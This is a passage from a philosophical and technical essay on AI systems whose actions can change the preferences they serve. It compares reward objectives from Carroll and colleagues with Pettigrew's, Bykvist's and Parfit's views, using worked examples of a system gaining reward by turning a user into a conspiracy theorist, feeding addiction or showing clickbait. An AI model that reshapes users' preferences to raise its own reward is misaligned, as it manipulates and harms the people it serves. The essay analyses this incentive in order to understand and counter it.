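The same diagnosis applies to choices that people will regret whatever they do. In *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), Bykvist imagines someone who must decide whether to marry and knows that either choice will lead to a preference for the other. Suppose the married self would rate marriage 60 and single life 70, and the single self would rate single life 40 and marriage 50. On Pettigrew's view, the regret is irrelevant, and what matters is that the married self would rate being married higher than the single self would rate being single (60 against 40). This comparison assumes that both selves' ratings are on one scale. Pettigrew also gives weight to the present self's values, using the weighted averages discussed in the next section.

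The objective that lets later preferences decide is final reward, where θ_H is the self present at the end:

R_θ_H(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ_H(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R_θ_H(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H)

Final reward avoids the mistake that Pettigrew found, because it scores each policy by the self which that policy produces. But when a system rather than the person chooses the policy, the system can raise the score either by improving the person's life or by producing a self who is easier to please, and the objective does not distinguish between the two. Suppose there is only one step. If the system exposes Bob, he ends as a conspiracy theorist and rates the exposure +100. If it does nothing, he ends as his natural self and rates that +10. Exposure therefore wins over one step, and over ten steps it wins by 1,000 to 100. The calculation leaves out the −100 that natural Bob would give to each exposure.

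This is why nearly any change counts as good under final reward if it leaves the person content enough. Objections the person had along the way don't count. It doesn't matter whether the system changed the person through good arguments or flattery, as long as the person doesn't mind in the end. By this standard, the assistant that soothed away Alice's worries about her health did well.

In the writer's curse, the best policy under final reward is to keep Derek writing poetry until the last step and then stop encouraging him. His ambition returns at that point, so he gives a high rating to a career he hated throughout.

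Later preferences may deserve authority only when the person acquired them in the right way. But this replaces a rule based on timing with a test of legitimate change, which needs its own defence. Some troubling cases also involve no manipulation. In her paper on big decisions, Ullmann-Margalit describes a man who hesitated to have children because he didn't want to become boring, as his friends had when they became parents. Eventually he had a child, became as boring as they were, and was happy, though his earlier self would not have approved.

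Ullmann-Margalit thinks each of these men could reason perfectly well from his own values, but she sees no third set of values, outside both, from which the decision could count as rational. Bykvist is more hopeful. As Carroll and colleagues summarise him, he thinks we should consider the people we could become and how each would evaluate the life they would be living, rather than judge the choice from the standpoint of any single time. Carroll and colleagues object that this means trusting the evaluations of future selves, which is questionable if someone may have tampered with them. The objection has force when an assistant benefits from the change, but much less in the father's case, since nobody set out to make him boring.

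### The preferences held at each moment

Real-time reward gives every self a say, but only about its own time:

R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R_θ_{H−1}(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H)

The reason to judge each moment by the preferences held at that moment is that the person living through it is the one it affects. This resembles medical practice, where doctors follow a competent patient's current decision even if the patient decided otherwise last week. But the doctor is not trying to maximise a total. A system that maximises real-time reward looks ahead and counts the ratings people will give after it has changed their preferences.

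Bob starts out natural, so the first exposure scores −100. It turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and every later exposure scores +100. Over H steps, constant exposure therefore scores −100 + 100(H − 1), while doing nothing scores 10H.

| Number of steps | Never expose Bob | Always expose Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Over two steps the system leaves Bob alone, because inaction gives 20 and exposure gives 0. From three steps on it makes him a conspiracy theorist, and mixing exposure with inaction never scores higher than the better of the two columns. (A table in the paper's appendix mistakenly lists exposure as optimal over any number of steps. The main text gives the same threshold as the arithmetic here.) A later section covers how the length of the plan affects such results in general.

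Someone committed to real-time reward could accept this result and argue that, if the numbers are right, Bob's life as a conspiracy theorist contains enough extra satisfaction to outweigh one bad step. Carroll and colleagues reply that this defence needs two contested assumptions: that the value of a life is the sum of the values of its moments, and that one self's +100 measures the same amount as another self's −100.

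One could also argue that the numbers must be wrong, because if natural Bob really objects to becoming a conspiracy theorist, he would rate the first exposure far lower. Over ten steps, that rating would have to be below −800 to change the outcome. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting. If natural Bob is allowed to choose his rating to get the result he wants, so is influenced Bob, and each will keep giving more extreme ratings to outweigh the other's.

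## Weighing earlier and later preferences against each other

If neither natural Bob's preferences nor influenced Bob's should decide the matter alone, perhaps both should count. Pettigrew develops this idea in detail. He treats a person's past, present and possible future selves as a group and asks how to combine their attitudes into one, as people already combine climate scientists' forecasts or citizens' votes.

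### A vote among selves

Suppose a woman must choose one place to live for good, and all anyone knows is how three of her selves would rank the options. At thirty she prefers the city, then the coast, then the mountains. At fifty she prefers the coast, then the mountains, then the city. At seventy she prefers the mountains, then the city, then the coast. If each self has one vote, the city beats the coast, the coast beats the mountains, and the mountains beat the city, each by two to one. Wherever she settles, two of her three selves would have preferred the same other place.

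The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that other methods besides majority voting have problems of this kind. He considered methods that turn any combination of individual rankings into one group ranking, and he set three conditions. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group should too. The group should not always copy the ranking of one particular individual. And the group's ordering of two options should depend only on how the individuals order those two. With three or more options, no method satisfies all three conditions.

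Pettigrew keeps the ban on dictators when the voters are selves. Aneri, who is choosing between the police and conservation work, should surely weigh her present values against the ones she would acquire, and she can't if one self always decides. But he gives up the third condition, which the Borda count, for instance, violates. This method gives an option more points the higher a self ranks it. In one of his examples, two people each choose among five careers. Every self of the first person orders librarian and police officer just as the matching self of the second person does, but they rank the other careers differently. Averaged over the futures each person might have, the Borda scores put librarian ahead for the first person (4.5 points to 4.25) and police officer ahead for the second (3.5 to 2.25). Pettigrew accepts this because a self that ranks three other careers between police officer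 and librarian shows a rough sign of a strong preference between the two.

In elections the Borda count also rewards people who misreport their rankings. Pettigrew replies that selves don't fill in ballots, and that the method would combine their true rankings. But he notes that someone set on joining the police could cultivate a dislike of books until librarian fell to the bottom of her present ranking. That ranking would then outweigh those of two possible future selves who would both rather be librarians, though he doubts that people can easily change their preferences this way.

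For the woman choosing where to live, the Borda count gives a three-way tie, with six points for each place. To break the tie, we would need to know how strongly each self prefers one place to another. Pettigrew shows how much information rankings can leave out by comparing two groups of three. In the first group, the members value option a at 10, 4 and 7, and option b at 1, 5 and 3. In the second, they value a at 5, 1 and 6, and b at 4, 10 and 4. In both groups, the first and third members prefer a and the second prefers b. But a has the higher average in the first group, 7 to 3, while b has the higher average in the second, 6 to 4.

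Arrow's theorem covers only methods that use rankings alone and must handle every possible combination of rankings, so it doesn't rule out every fair way to combine a person's selves. Many lives involve a narrower range of rankings. Suppose a person's tastes drift steadily from loud places to quiet ones, and each self likes a place less the further its noise level is from that self's ideal. Majority voting among an odd number of selves then never produces a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A.

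### The Aggregate Utility Solution

Pettigrew averages utilities instead of rankings, and he calls his proposal the Aggregate Utility Solution. Each self has its own utilities, which we can call local because they express the values the person holds at that time. The person should decide by a global utility, which is a weighted average of the local ones. For an option a and a possible course of events s, the global utility is

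U_G(a, s) = α₁U₁(a, s) + α₂U₂(a, s) + … + αₙUₙ(a, s)

where U₁ to Uₙ belong to the selves who exist in s, and the weights α₁ to αₙ are never negative and sum to one. The person then works out

V(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) · U_G(a, s)

using present beliefs about how likely each course of events is, and picks the option with the highest V.

Pettigrew averages the utilities of a person's different selves but not their beliefs. He argues that all the selves want their beliefs to be true, so the others have no complaint if the present self has taken proper account of what they believe. He does not think that values aim at a shared truth in the same way. A self whose values the decision ignored could therefore complain that it was unfair, even if it was well informed.

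Aneri's choice shows how the rule works, again with invented numbers. Suppose she now values conservation work at 60 and police work at 40, but would value police work at 61 if she joined the police. If she chooses conservation, her values stay as they are and the average is 60. If she joins the police and her present self has weight α, the average is 40α + 61(1 − α), or 61 − 21α, which is higher than 60 only if α is below about 0.05. Pettigrew's rule can therefore explain why she might reasonably turn down a life that would suit her later self slightly better.

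### Averaging the two Bobs

We can apply the same idea to Bob. The arithmetic here is neither Pettigrew's nor Carroll and colleagues', but the ratings are the ones in Carroll and colleagues' example. Natural Bob rates exposure to conspiracy theories −100 and inaction +10, and influenced Bob rates them +100 and −100. Suppose first that both Bobs count whatever the system does, with weight w for natural Bob and 1 − w for influenced Bob. The scores per step are:

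exposure: −100w + 100(1 − w) = 100 − 200w

inaction: 10w − 100(1 − w) = 110w − 100

Inaction wins only if w is greater than 200/310, or about 0.65.

| Weights and scale | Exposure, per step | Inaction, per step |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0 | −45 |
| 0.7 for natural Bob, 0.3 for influenced Bob | −40 | −23 |
| Equal weights, with influenced Bob's ratings halved | −25 | −20 |

If Bob's earlier and later preferences get equal weight, the system should turn him into a conspiracy theorist. The last row reverses that result just by measuring influenced Bob's likes and dislikes in units twice as large, which halves the numbers without changing what he prefers.

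Pettigrew's own formula differs from this calculation because it averages only the selves who exist in a given course of events. If Bob starts out natural and the system never exposes him, natural Bob is the only self, and inaction scores 10 per step. If the system always exposes him, natural Bob exists at the first step and influenced Bob afterwards, so exposure scores 100 − 200α, where α is natural Bob's weight. Inaction now scores higher if α is above 0.45. With equal weights for the two selves, it scores 10 and exposure scores 0. But "equal weights" could also mean weighting every step equally. Over ten steps, natural Bob would then get a tenth of the weight, and exposure would score 80 to inaction's 10.

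An assistant that knew every rating and every probability of change would still need someone to supply the weights and a common scale for these sums, and to decide whether a version of Bob who never comes to exist should count.

### Measuring two selves on one scale

The assistant can't learn the scale by watching more closely, because a person's preferences fix a utility function only up to a choice of zero and unit, much as the same temperature can be written as 20 degrees Celsius or 68 degrees Fahrenheit. In the usual statistical model of human choice, a parameter β measures how reliably a person picks the better option, and doubling the utilities while halving β gives the same predictions. Someone who sees only influenced Bob's choices therefore can't tell whether he cares a great deal and chooses carelessly, or cares half as much and chooses twice as reliably.

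The zero point of the rating scale can matter too. If we count both Bobs' ratings whatever happens, adding a constant to all of influenced Bob's ratings raises both options equally, so their ranking stays the same. But when only existing selves count, the constant changes only the score of exposure. In the ten-step case above, exposure beat inaction by 80 to 10. If we subtract 100 from each of influenced Bob's ratings, he still prefers exposure by 200 points, but exposure now scores −10 and loses to inaction's 10.

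Many economists have doubted that utilities can be compared between people, and the philosopher R. A. Briggs argued in 2015 that the same problem arises between one person's selves at different times. Pettigrew disagrees. One method he considers, the zero-one rule, assigns 0 to each self's worst outcome and 1 to its best. If Bob's two selves count equally, this produces an exact tie, because each option is best for one self and worst for the other. The rule also treats a self who barely cares as if it cared as much as a self with everything at stake.

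Another approach looks for an anchor, meaning a difference between two outcomes that matters equally to both selves. We might assume that avoiding a day of toothache is worth as much to Alice at forty as it was at thirty, and express her other preferences as multiples of that. A person's earlier and later selves usually share a body and many values, so anchors should be easier to find for them than for strangers. The toothache assumption is reasonable in ordinary cases, but it could be wrong. We couldn't tell from Alice's choices alone whether toothache had come to bother her more or everything else had come to matter less to her.

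A third approach, which economists associate with John Harsanyi, is to compare whole positions, meaning a person's circumstances together with their tastes. For example, someone could be asked whether they would rather be natural Bob, left alone, or influenced Bob, with his tastes and a steady supply of conspiracy theories. Someone who can answer such questions consistently has a common scale for comparing the two. But the two Bobs may answer differently, and a designer then has to decide whose answers to use.

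Perhaps a good enough brain scan could compare how intensely natural Bob and influenced Bob feel. A designer who thought only feeling mattered could use that comparison to weigh their preferences. Someone who thinks natural Bob's calm objection deserves as much weight as influenced Bob's excitement would want a different measure.

A shared scale also has to be robust to exaggeration. In the equal-weights calculation where both Bobs always count, natural Bob could get his way by rating exposure below −190 instead of −100. The full-knowledge case assumes sincere ratings, but people may exaggerate to a system that learns from what they tell it. The zero-one rule stops a self from gaining by inflating its whole scale, but with three or more options, it can still exaggerate how bad the middle ones are.

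### How much each self should weigh

Pettigrew thinks rationality requires only that the weights sum to one (Burri, 2022, *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*). But he does think some weights are more reasonable than others. He would give more weight to selves closely connected to the present self through shared memories and similar values. This protects people from abandoning their values as soon as another set would be easier to satisfy. He would also give weight to a past self whose sacrifices now benefit the present self, if benefiting from them is just.

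On this view Fernando, who is deciding whether to commit part of his pension to charity, may act on his present, generous preference. In the published version of the case, his retired self would rather spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Burri replies with Fernanda, whose values change in the opposite direction. She wants to spend the money on portraits now but knows that she will want to give it away once she retires. Connectedness favours the portraits, but Burri thinks one could reasonably say that her later values are morally better and so deserve more weight.

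Pettigrew's theory allows for this, since he doesn't claim to list every consideration that bears on the weights. But Burri thinks this openness limits the theory's practical use. Fernando can describe whatever he decides as maximising some weighted average, so the average gives him little help in deciding. She recommends the book anyway, because she doubts that decision theory can do much better.

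Connectedness raises a further difficulty for an assistant. A person who weighs selves by how close they are to the present one always has a present self to measure from. Suppose that whichever Bob is deciding gives himself a weight of 0.7 and the other Bob 0.3, and that both always count. Natural Bob then chooses inaction, as the table above shows, while Influenced Bob chooses exposure, which scores 40 per step against −67. An assistant that acts for Bob over many years would have to decide which Bob to measure from, which again means choosing between his earlier and later preferences.

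For the same reason, a person who uses such weights may keep revising plans. Each time Bob's present self changed, someone could offer to undo his arrangements for a fee. Pettigrew considers this worry when discussing an objection by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, and answers that being exploitable does not by itself make a person irrational. That may be right about people, but an assistant's owner could still have good reason to complain if the assistant paid to make a booking and then paid to cancel it.

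### When adding up overrides agreement

A weighted average over a fixed set of selves respects what they all agree on, which is the least one might expect of any method of combining them. If every self rates inaction above influence, inaction also has the higher weighted average, whatever the weights. But this isn't guaranteed when the choice determines which selves get counted.

In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a person's two possible selves both prefer inaction by the system, but real-time reward, which rates each step by the self present at that step, still favours influence. The initial self rates inaction 5 and influence 0 per step, and the influenced self rates inaction 25 and influence 20. Over ten steps, doing nothing scores 50. The best policy by real-time reward influences the person at the first nine steps and then stops. It scores 0 at the first step, 20 at each of the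 next eight, and 25 at the last, for a total of 185. Yet both selves would prefer that the system do nothing. The initial self would rate the policy 5 in total, against 50 for doing nothing, and the influenced self would rate it 205, against 250.

Pettigrew's average can have the same result if it includes only existing selves. Doing nothing scores 5 per step, because only the initial self exists. Constant influence scores 20(1 − α), where α is the initial self's weight, so it scores higher unless the initial self has at least three quarters of the weight. Whether this is a mistake depends partly on what the influenced self's extra 20 points mean. If they reflect a habit of giving higher scores, we should subtract them, which removes the case for influence. If the influenced person really is much happier, someone who cares most about happiness could accept the result. But accepting it would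 mean overruling the person both before and after the change, which is hard to describe as serving that person's preferences.

Pettigrew does not treat unanimity as binding, because people can agree for conflicting reasons. In his example, ten miners are trapped in one of two flooding shafts. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten, blocking the wrong one saves none, and blocking neither saves nine. One rescuer is certain the miners are in shaft A, and the other is certain they are in shaft B. Both agree that blocking some shaft would be better than blocking neither. But if we give their beliefs equal weight, blocking either shaft saves five miners on average, so together they should block neither.

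That is a good reason to check the reasons behind an agreement, but the two selves in Carroll and colleagues' example do not disagree about any fact. They also rank the two actions in the same order by the same margin.

His own rule also overrides some unanimous preferences that are harder to dismiss. He imagines deciding whether to adopt a child called Sophie. He values not adopting at 1 throughout, and at present values adopting her at 2, whether she turns out to be an introvert or an extrovert. As he gets to know her, his values change with his beliefs about her temperament. When he is 75 percent confident that she is an introvert, he values having an introverted daughter at 6 and an extroverted one at −10, which makes adoption worth 0.75 × 6 − 0.25 × 10 = 2. Adoption is worth 2 to him at every time, so each of his selves prefers it. But if each possible future also specifies Sophie's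 actual temperament, then in some futures a self has guessed wrong and contributes a −10. If the selves at three different times have equal weights, adopting then scores 0 overall, so the rule favours not adopting, which still scores 1.

The example adapts a problem that Matthias Hild found in methods for combining the views of groups. A decision shouldn't depend on how finely someone describes the possibilities. Pettigrew admits that his favoured rule is vulnerable to this problem, but argues that he can solve it. Any solution that simply picks one level of description as the right one would add another choice that the selves' preferences don't determine.

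### Lives nobody can yet imagine, and lives nobody leads

Paul objects that a person facing a transformative experience can't supply the numbers that calculations like Pettigrew's require. Pettigrew replies that they can treat their future utilities as one more thing they are unsure about. In his theory, each possible course of events specifies both what will happen and what the person will come to value, and the person assigns a probability to each course. Paul also objects that someone who decides about parenthood by relying on other people's experience, without grasping what their own would be like, is not choosing authentically. Sarah Moss raises a related worry that probabilities can't substitute for knowledge in these decisions.

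Both worries are serious for a person choosing alone. They have less force against the assistant in Carroll and colleagues' argument, because it knows how each self would rate each step. It could give a prospective parent the missing number. The parent might not grasp what the number stands for, and might reasonably refuse to decide by it, but the assistant would have the same trouble weighing the selves' ratings against each other whether or not the parent understood.

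Bykvist's work bears more directly on which ratings to count. He holds that what a person prudently ought to do doesn't depend on how they would have felt about a life they never led. If so, influenced Bob's −100 for inaction should drop out of the first calculation, since he would be rating a life he doesn't lead. That supports counting only the selves who exist. Counting only those selves also makes the choice of zero important, for the reason given above, and allows the system to override a preference that all the selves share.

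In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist argues that two natural ideas may contradict each other. One is that a person's preferences settle which of two lives is better for them, and the other is that their desires settle whether a life is good for them. Suppose, with invented ratings, that a married woman rates marriage +10 and single life +20, but if she were single she would rate marriage −10 and single life −20. Judged by how she would feel about each life while living it, marriage is good for her and single life is bad. But judged by her preference when married, single life is better, which oddly makes a bad life better for her than a good one. Averaging utilities relies on how high each self's ratings are, so anyone who thinks well-being depends only on comparisons will object to it.

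There may be no single quantity to average. Moreno, replying to Bykvist in 2025, argues that well-being at a time is not a unified concept and that we have to divide questions about it into separate ones. She starts from Thomas Nagel's example of someone who prefers adventure to quiet when young and changes their mind in old age. If Moreno is right, a designer who asks how good Bob's third step was for him may need to specify which question they mean before anyone can give a number.

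In a review for *The Philosophical Quarterly*, Strohmaier (2021) thinks that higher-order utilities, which concern what values to have, deserve more than the three pages Pettigrew gives them, especially since they come up again later in the book.

### Improvements that run in circles

Economists have asked whether they could avoid a common scale. In a 1953 article on the welfare economics of variable tastes, Harsanyi considered how to judge a person's welfare when their tastes have changed. One cautious test would count a change in the person's situation as an improvement only if they prefer it under both their old and new tastes. This test needs only rankings, and it gives neither the earlier nor the later self grounds to object.

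But a series of such improvements can lead nowhere. Take the three rankings from the start of this section, and suppose now that the woman's tastes depend on where she lives:

| Where she lives | How she then ranks the three places |
|---|---|
| Coast | City, coast, mountains |
| City | Mountains, city, coast |
| Mountains | Coast, mountains, city |

Suppose a woman who lives on the coast would prefer to live in the city. She moves there and is glad she did, because she still ranks the city above the coast. But she now prefers the mountains to the city, so she moves again, and afterwards she still ranks the mountains above the city. Once there, she prefers the coast to the mountains, and after moving back she still does. She has paid for three moves and approved of each one both before and after making it, but she is living where she started.

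The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker has studied when improvements of this kind can run in circles, and he connects the answer to adaptive preferences, which shift in favour of what a person already has. A weak form of adaptation doesn't rule out circles, since the woman in the example never regrets a move and still goes in a circle. A stronger condition does rule them out. If she prefers one place to another while living anywhere at all, she must also prefer it while living in it. Her tastes break this condition, because in the city she ranks the mountains above the coast, but in the mountains she ranks the coast above them.

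We can check that the condition works with a short argument (simplified for rankings, not von Weizsäcker's own proof). Suppose she would move from the coast to the city, from the city to the mountains, and from the mountains back to the coast. In the mountains she prefers the coast to the mountains, so by the condition she still does when she lives on the coast. There she prefers the city to the coast, and therefore the city to the mountains. By the condition again, she still prefers the city to the mountains when she lives in the city. But then she wouldn't move from the city to the mountains, so the circle can't exist. The same reasoning works for longer circles, as long as her ranking in each place is consistent.

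Bob's preferences satisfy the condition. If we treat being left alone and being constantly exposed as two places to live, natural Bob prefers the first and influenced Bob prefers the second. Neither would approve of moving, so the preferences don't form a cycle. Under the test, the system should leave Bob as he is, whether it meets him as natural Bob or as someone who is already a conspiracy theorist.

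## When the system that serves the preferences can also change them

The system can't stay out of the dispute between Bob's two selves, because whatever it does helps determine which Bob will judge the result. In Carroll and colleagues' example, if the system leaves Bob alone when he is a conspiracy theorist, he turns back into natural Bob at the next step. To keep him a conspiracy theorist, the system has to expose him to the theories repeatedly.

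### Choosing the judges

When an assistant settles a dispute between different people, its decision usually doesn't change whose preferences there are to satisfy. Alice and her flatmate will both still be there tomorrow, whichever of them the assistant sides with. Bob's case is more like a landlord who wants happy tenants in an unheated house. The landlord could install heating or rent only to people who like the cold, and either way his tenants would say in a survey that they were happy.

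Suppose designers count only the selves who come to exist, and approve a policy if the Bob who lives under it at the end is content. They would approve both never exposing Bob and always exposing him, because each policy ends with a Bob who likes it. If they then prefer the policy with the more enthusiastic Bob, the system has an incentive to produce the Bob who gives higher ratings. Natural Bob would have objected, but the designers don't count his objection because he no longer exists.

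Designers could instead count every self the system could produce, whether or not it does. But then the right policy depends on how powerful the system is. A system that can't persuade Bob of anything has to satisfy only natural Bob, while one that could turn him into a conspiracy theorist must also weigh the conspiracy theorist's wishes. Upgrading the software could therefore weaken Bob's claim to be left alone, which seems odd.

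These problems can arise between different people too. An assistant could talk the flatmate into loving vegetables, and government policies affect which people are born. But some preference changes are outside the system's control. In the first version of Alice's story, she changes her mind without the assistant's help. If nothing the assistant does affects what she will prefer, it has two fixed sets of preferences to serve, much as it does with the flatmates. The extra difficulty therefore comes from the system's power to influence which preferences it has to serve, rather than from change itself, which counts against the literal reading of "preference changes themselves". In practice, change and influence will often occur together, because an assistant that talks to someone every day will probably affect them.

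### Creating a desire and then satisfying it

If a system gives someone a new desire and then satisfies it, has it done them any good? In Appendix I of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines offering to improve someone's life by injecting them with an addictive drug. The person will then wake every morning with a very strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful at first, but it becomes very painful if it goes unsatisfied for an hour. The injections don't feel good or bad either. Parfit promises a lifetime's supply, so the person can always satisfy the desire at once.

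Parfit uses the case against theories on which a life goes better the more desire satisfaction it contains in total. On such a theory, the drug is a great benefit because it adds one strong, satisfied desire every day. The person may dislike the idea of becoming an addict, but thousands of satisfied cravings outweigh that one desire. Real-time reward can also favor the addiction. Suppose an ordinary day scores 10, a day with a satisfied craving scores 11, and the day of the first injection subtracts 1,000 points. After a little under three years, the addiction has the higher total.

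A defender of this result might point to acquired tastes. If a friend teaches you to love opera and then gives you tickets, you seem better off, even though you didn't want to see opera before. But opera-lovers enjoy opera, and Parfit describes the drug so that nobody enjoys it. The comparison may show only that new pleasures are good for people. A designer who concluded this would want the objective to measure how people feel rather than how strongly they want things. That objective rules out the drug, but it still favours soothing Alice's worries about her health if she then enjoys life more.

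Others hold that satisfying a new desire only cancels the need that came with it. The philosopher Christoph Fehige defended this view, which he called antifrustrationism, in 1998. If we paint a certain tree in Sydney red and give Kate a pill that makes her want it to be red, he argues, we haven't done her a favour. An objective based on this view would count only shortfalls, the gaps between what a self gets and the best it could have had. If Bob starts out natural and the system never exposes him, there is no shortfall. The first exposure creates a shortfall of 110 points, because natural Bob rates it −100 when he could have had +10, and no later satisfaction makes up for it. The system therefore leaves natural Bob alone, however long the plan is.

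An objective that counts only shortfalls rewards a system for removing desires that are hard to satisfy. If Alice badly wants to run a marathon and keeps failing, the system can reduce her shortfall by training her or by talking her out of the goal, which may be quicker.

Parfit himself suggests counting only global desires, which concern a person's life as a whole or a large part of it. Most people would prefer a life without the addiction to a life with it, even if each morning's craving were satisfied, so on this view the drug does them no good. This works well when the addict still wishes he had never started, but less well for influenced Bob, whose global desire is to go on being a conspiracy theorist. Someone would still have to decide whether to count influenced Bob's view of his life or uninfluenced Bob's.

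### What counts as influence

Whether a system has influenced someone depends on what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues compare against the inaction policy, under which each possible sequence of selves has some probability. Another policy influences the person if it changes any of those probabilities. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy optimal under it influences the person.

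By this definition, keeping someone the same can count as influence. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist who would recover on his own, preventing his recovery is influence. Teaching him statistics is too. The definition covers both good and bad influence, whether the system uses arguments or tricks.

The definition also covers side effects. Earlier work by Tom Everitt and co-authors used a narrower definition, based on whether a system could achieve a different score if it could also set the person's preferences directly. Carroll and colleagues chose a broader one because a system can change people without gaining anything from the change itself. Under initial reward, for example, the system gains nothing from making Derek hate being a poet. But the life it steers him into has that effect, and he is no better off for its being a by-product.

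### Why influence pays over a long enough plan

Theorem 1 of the paper shows that real-time reward creates an incentive for influence in a fairly broad class of cases. These cases have finitely many situations and two selves, an initial one and an influenced one. The outcome of every action is certain. The initial self becomes the influenced self only if the system takes a particular action in a particular situation that it can reach, and the change is permanent.

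The theorem compares two long-run averages. The first is the reward per step that some policy achieves after the change, as rated by the influenced self. The second is the best reward per step that the system can achieve without ever causing the change, as rated by the initial self. If the first exceeds the second by any fixed amount, every optimal policy influences the person once the plan is long enough.

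The proof rests on the fact that a one-off cost can't outweigh a gain that keeps recurring. Let C be the reward that the system gives up in bringing about the change, and g the average gain per step afterwards. After n more steps, influence is ahead by roughly

g·n − C

which is positive once n is greater than C/g. If the change costs 500 points and then brings in 12 points per step instead of 10, it pays for itself after 250 steps. If it costs 5,000 points, it takes 2,500 steps. Strong objections from the initial self therefore delay the incentive but don't remove it.

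The conditions make this reasoning exact. In a finite world without chance, any policy that always acts the same way in the same situation ends up repeating a loop, so it has a definite long-run average. Because the change is permanent, the gain lasts. (The written proof compares a finite number of policies, although the best policy for a plan of fixed length may also depend on how much time is left. The result survives, because any long path without influence consists of loops plus a short remainder, and none of those loops has a higher average than the best one.)

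The theorem does not cover Bob's case, because his preferences change back if the system does nothing. The result is still similar, because the system can keep exposing him, which, as shown earlier, is worthwhile from three steps on.

The theorem assumes that the two selves' ratings share a scale. If the influenced self's 12 points per step are worth only 6 of the initial self's, the incentive disappears. The theorem also doesn't show that influence is harmful, because a patient who enjoys life more after successful therapy could meet the same condition. Finally, it describes only optimal policies, which a real training process may not find.

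### Longer and shorter plans

Researchers have disagreed about whether designers should keep the planning horizon short. Some recommended short horizons to avoid influence, while others found incentives for influence even in systems that plan a single step ahead. Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement by separating three effects of the horizon.

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If changing someone's mind takes twenty conversations, a system trained on single conversations can't carry out the whole plan during training, so it can't learn that the plan increases reward. A longer horizon also gives the system more time to make up for reward it loses while influencing someone, as in Bob's case. But it can also remove an incentive to influence someone, by counting later losses of reward that a shorter horizon would leave out.

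In Carroll and colleagues' example of this last effect, a misleading clickbait headline gets a better response now but makes the reader lose faith in the recommendations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trusting reader rates clickbait 10 and honest news 8. After clickbait, the reader rates the next item 3, whatever it is, until honest news restores their trust. A system that plans one step ahead shows clickbait. A system that plans two steps ahead starts with news, because news followed by clickbait scores 18, while clickbait followed by anything scores 13.

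The best two-step plan still ends with clickbait, because the loss of trust comes after the plan is over. A system that makes a new two-step plan at every step keeps choosing news and never gets to the clickbait.

According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and its test succeeded. They also warn, as a hypothetical, that a longer horizon could let a system discover how to make its users addicted. The same influence can become worthwhile and then stop being worthwhile as the horizon grows. In one of their constructed examples, doing nothing scores 1 per step. Influencing the person loses 10 points at each of the first two steps, then gains 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero.

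| Steps in the plan | Total for doing nothing | Total for influence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | −20 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 15 | 15 | 19 |
| 16 | 16 | 15 |

Influence is optimal only for plans of six to fifteen steps. A designer who knew all these numbers could pick a horizon that avoided this influence. But a real system can influence people in many ways, each optimal over its own range of horizons, and a horizon that rules out one may allow another. The designer would also have to decide which kinds of influence to rule out.

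### Three objectives meant to remove the incentive

Three of the eight objectives introduced earlier try to remove the incentive for influence, each in a different way.

**Myopic reward** maximises the current self's rating of the current step. It leaves natural Bob alone, but it fails with clickbait. It also keeps a conspiracy theorist as he is, even without planning ahead, because he asks for the same thing at each step. Myopia also sacrifices long-term benefits. A tutor who cared only about how a pupil liked the current answer would have little reason to set hard exercises.

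Designers may also think a system is myopic when it isn't. Carroll and colleagues describe recommender systems that choose one video at a time but score each candidate by a long-term measure, such as how long the viewer will keep watching in that session. YouTube did this in 2016. Such a system works in a cycle:

1. A model predicts the total watch time that will follow each candidate video.
2. The system shows the video with the highest prediction.
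3. Engineers record what happens and retrain the model on the new data.

Each round of retraining teaches the model what tends to follow a video under the system's latest way of choosing, and the next version uses those predictions to choose videos. Repeating this cycle is a standard way to solve long-term planning problems. If the predictions are accurate enough, the cycle approaches the policy that maximises the long-term measure, even though the system plans only one step ahead at each choice. Carroll and colleagues note that real systems may not reach that policy, because their predictions are imperfect, their users change, and other software filters and reorders the results.

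*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a related loop involving language models. Developers train models on people's preferences, the models' answers influence those preferences, and developers collect the changed preferences to train the next models. Most language models learn from all their users together, so the loop could affect even people whose individual preferences a model never learned.

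**Natural shifts reward** scores each step using the ratings of the selves that would probably have been present if the system had done nothing. The system therefore can't raise its score by producing a self who is easier to please. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, he would have recovered by the second step without the system, so natural Bob's ratings apply from then on. Over a fixed ten-step plan, the system exposes him once and stops.

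This approach may serve preferences the person no longer holds. Without the system, Derek would have gone on dreaming of being a poet, so the system uses the dreamer's ratings at every step and pushes him into a life he hates. A reader who had seen only honest news would still be trusting and would rate clickbait 10, so the system shows clickbait at every step to a reader who is now disillusioned. Making a new plan at each step helps in some cases, but it brings back Bob's lock-in. Each plan starts from Bob as he is now and exposes him once, so the next plan starts from a conspiracy theorist again.

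**Constrained real-time reward** allows only policies that leave the probability of every sequence of selves unchanged. This removes influence by definition, and it gives acceptable results for Bob and Derek, whom it leaves alone. But in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only policy it selects is to do nothing. It rules out good influence along with bad. Suppose a man would become bitter if his debts went unpaid. The constraint forbids an assistant from helping him pay them, because that would change which self he becomes.

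Under both natural shifts reward and constrained real-time reward, a system gives up the chance to help people change for the better in ways they wouldn't have managed alone. Providing that help may be the whole purpose of a tutor or a therapy chatbot.

### What doing nothing means

These two objectives and the definition of influence all depend on the inaction policy, and it is often unclear what that policy is. For a thermostat, inaction can mean staying off, but for a news feed it could mean showing the newest items, the most popular ones, or a blank page. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat honest news as the default because they expect a system based on readers' votes would show it. They admit this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

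The choice of default can change whether an action is allowed. If clickbait is the default, the reader in our example would have been disillusioned without any intervention. Showing honest news then counts as influence because it restores the reader's trust, so constrained real-time reward forbids it.

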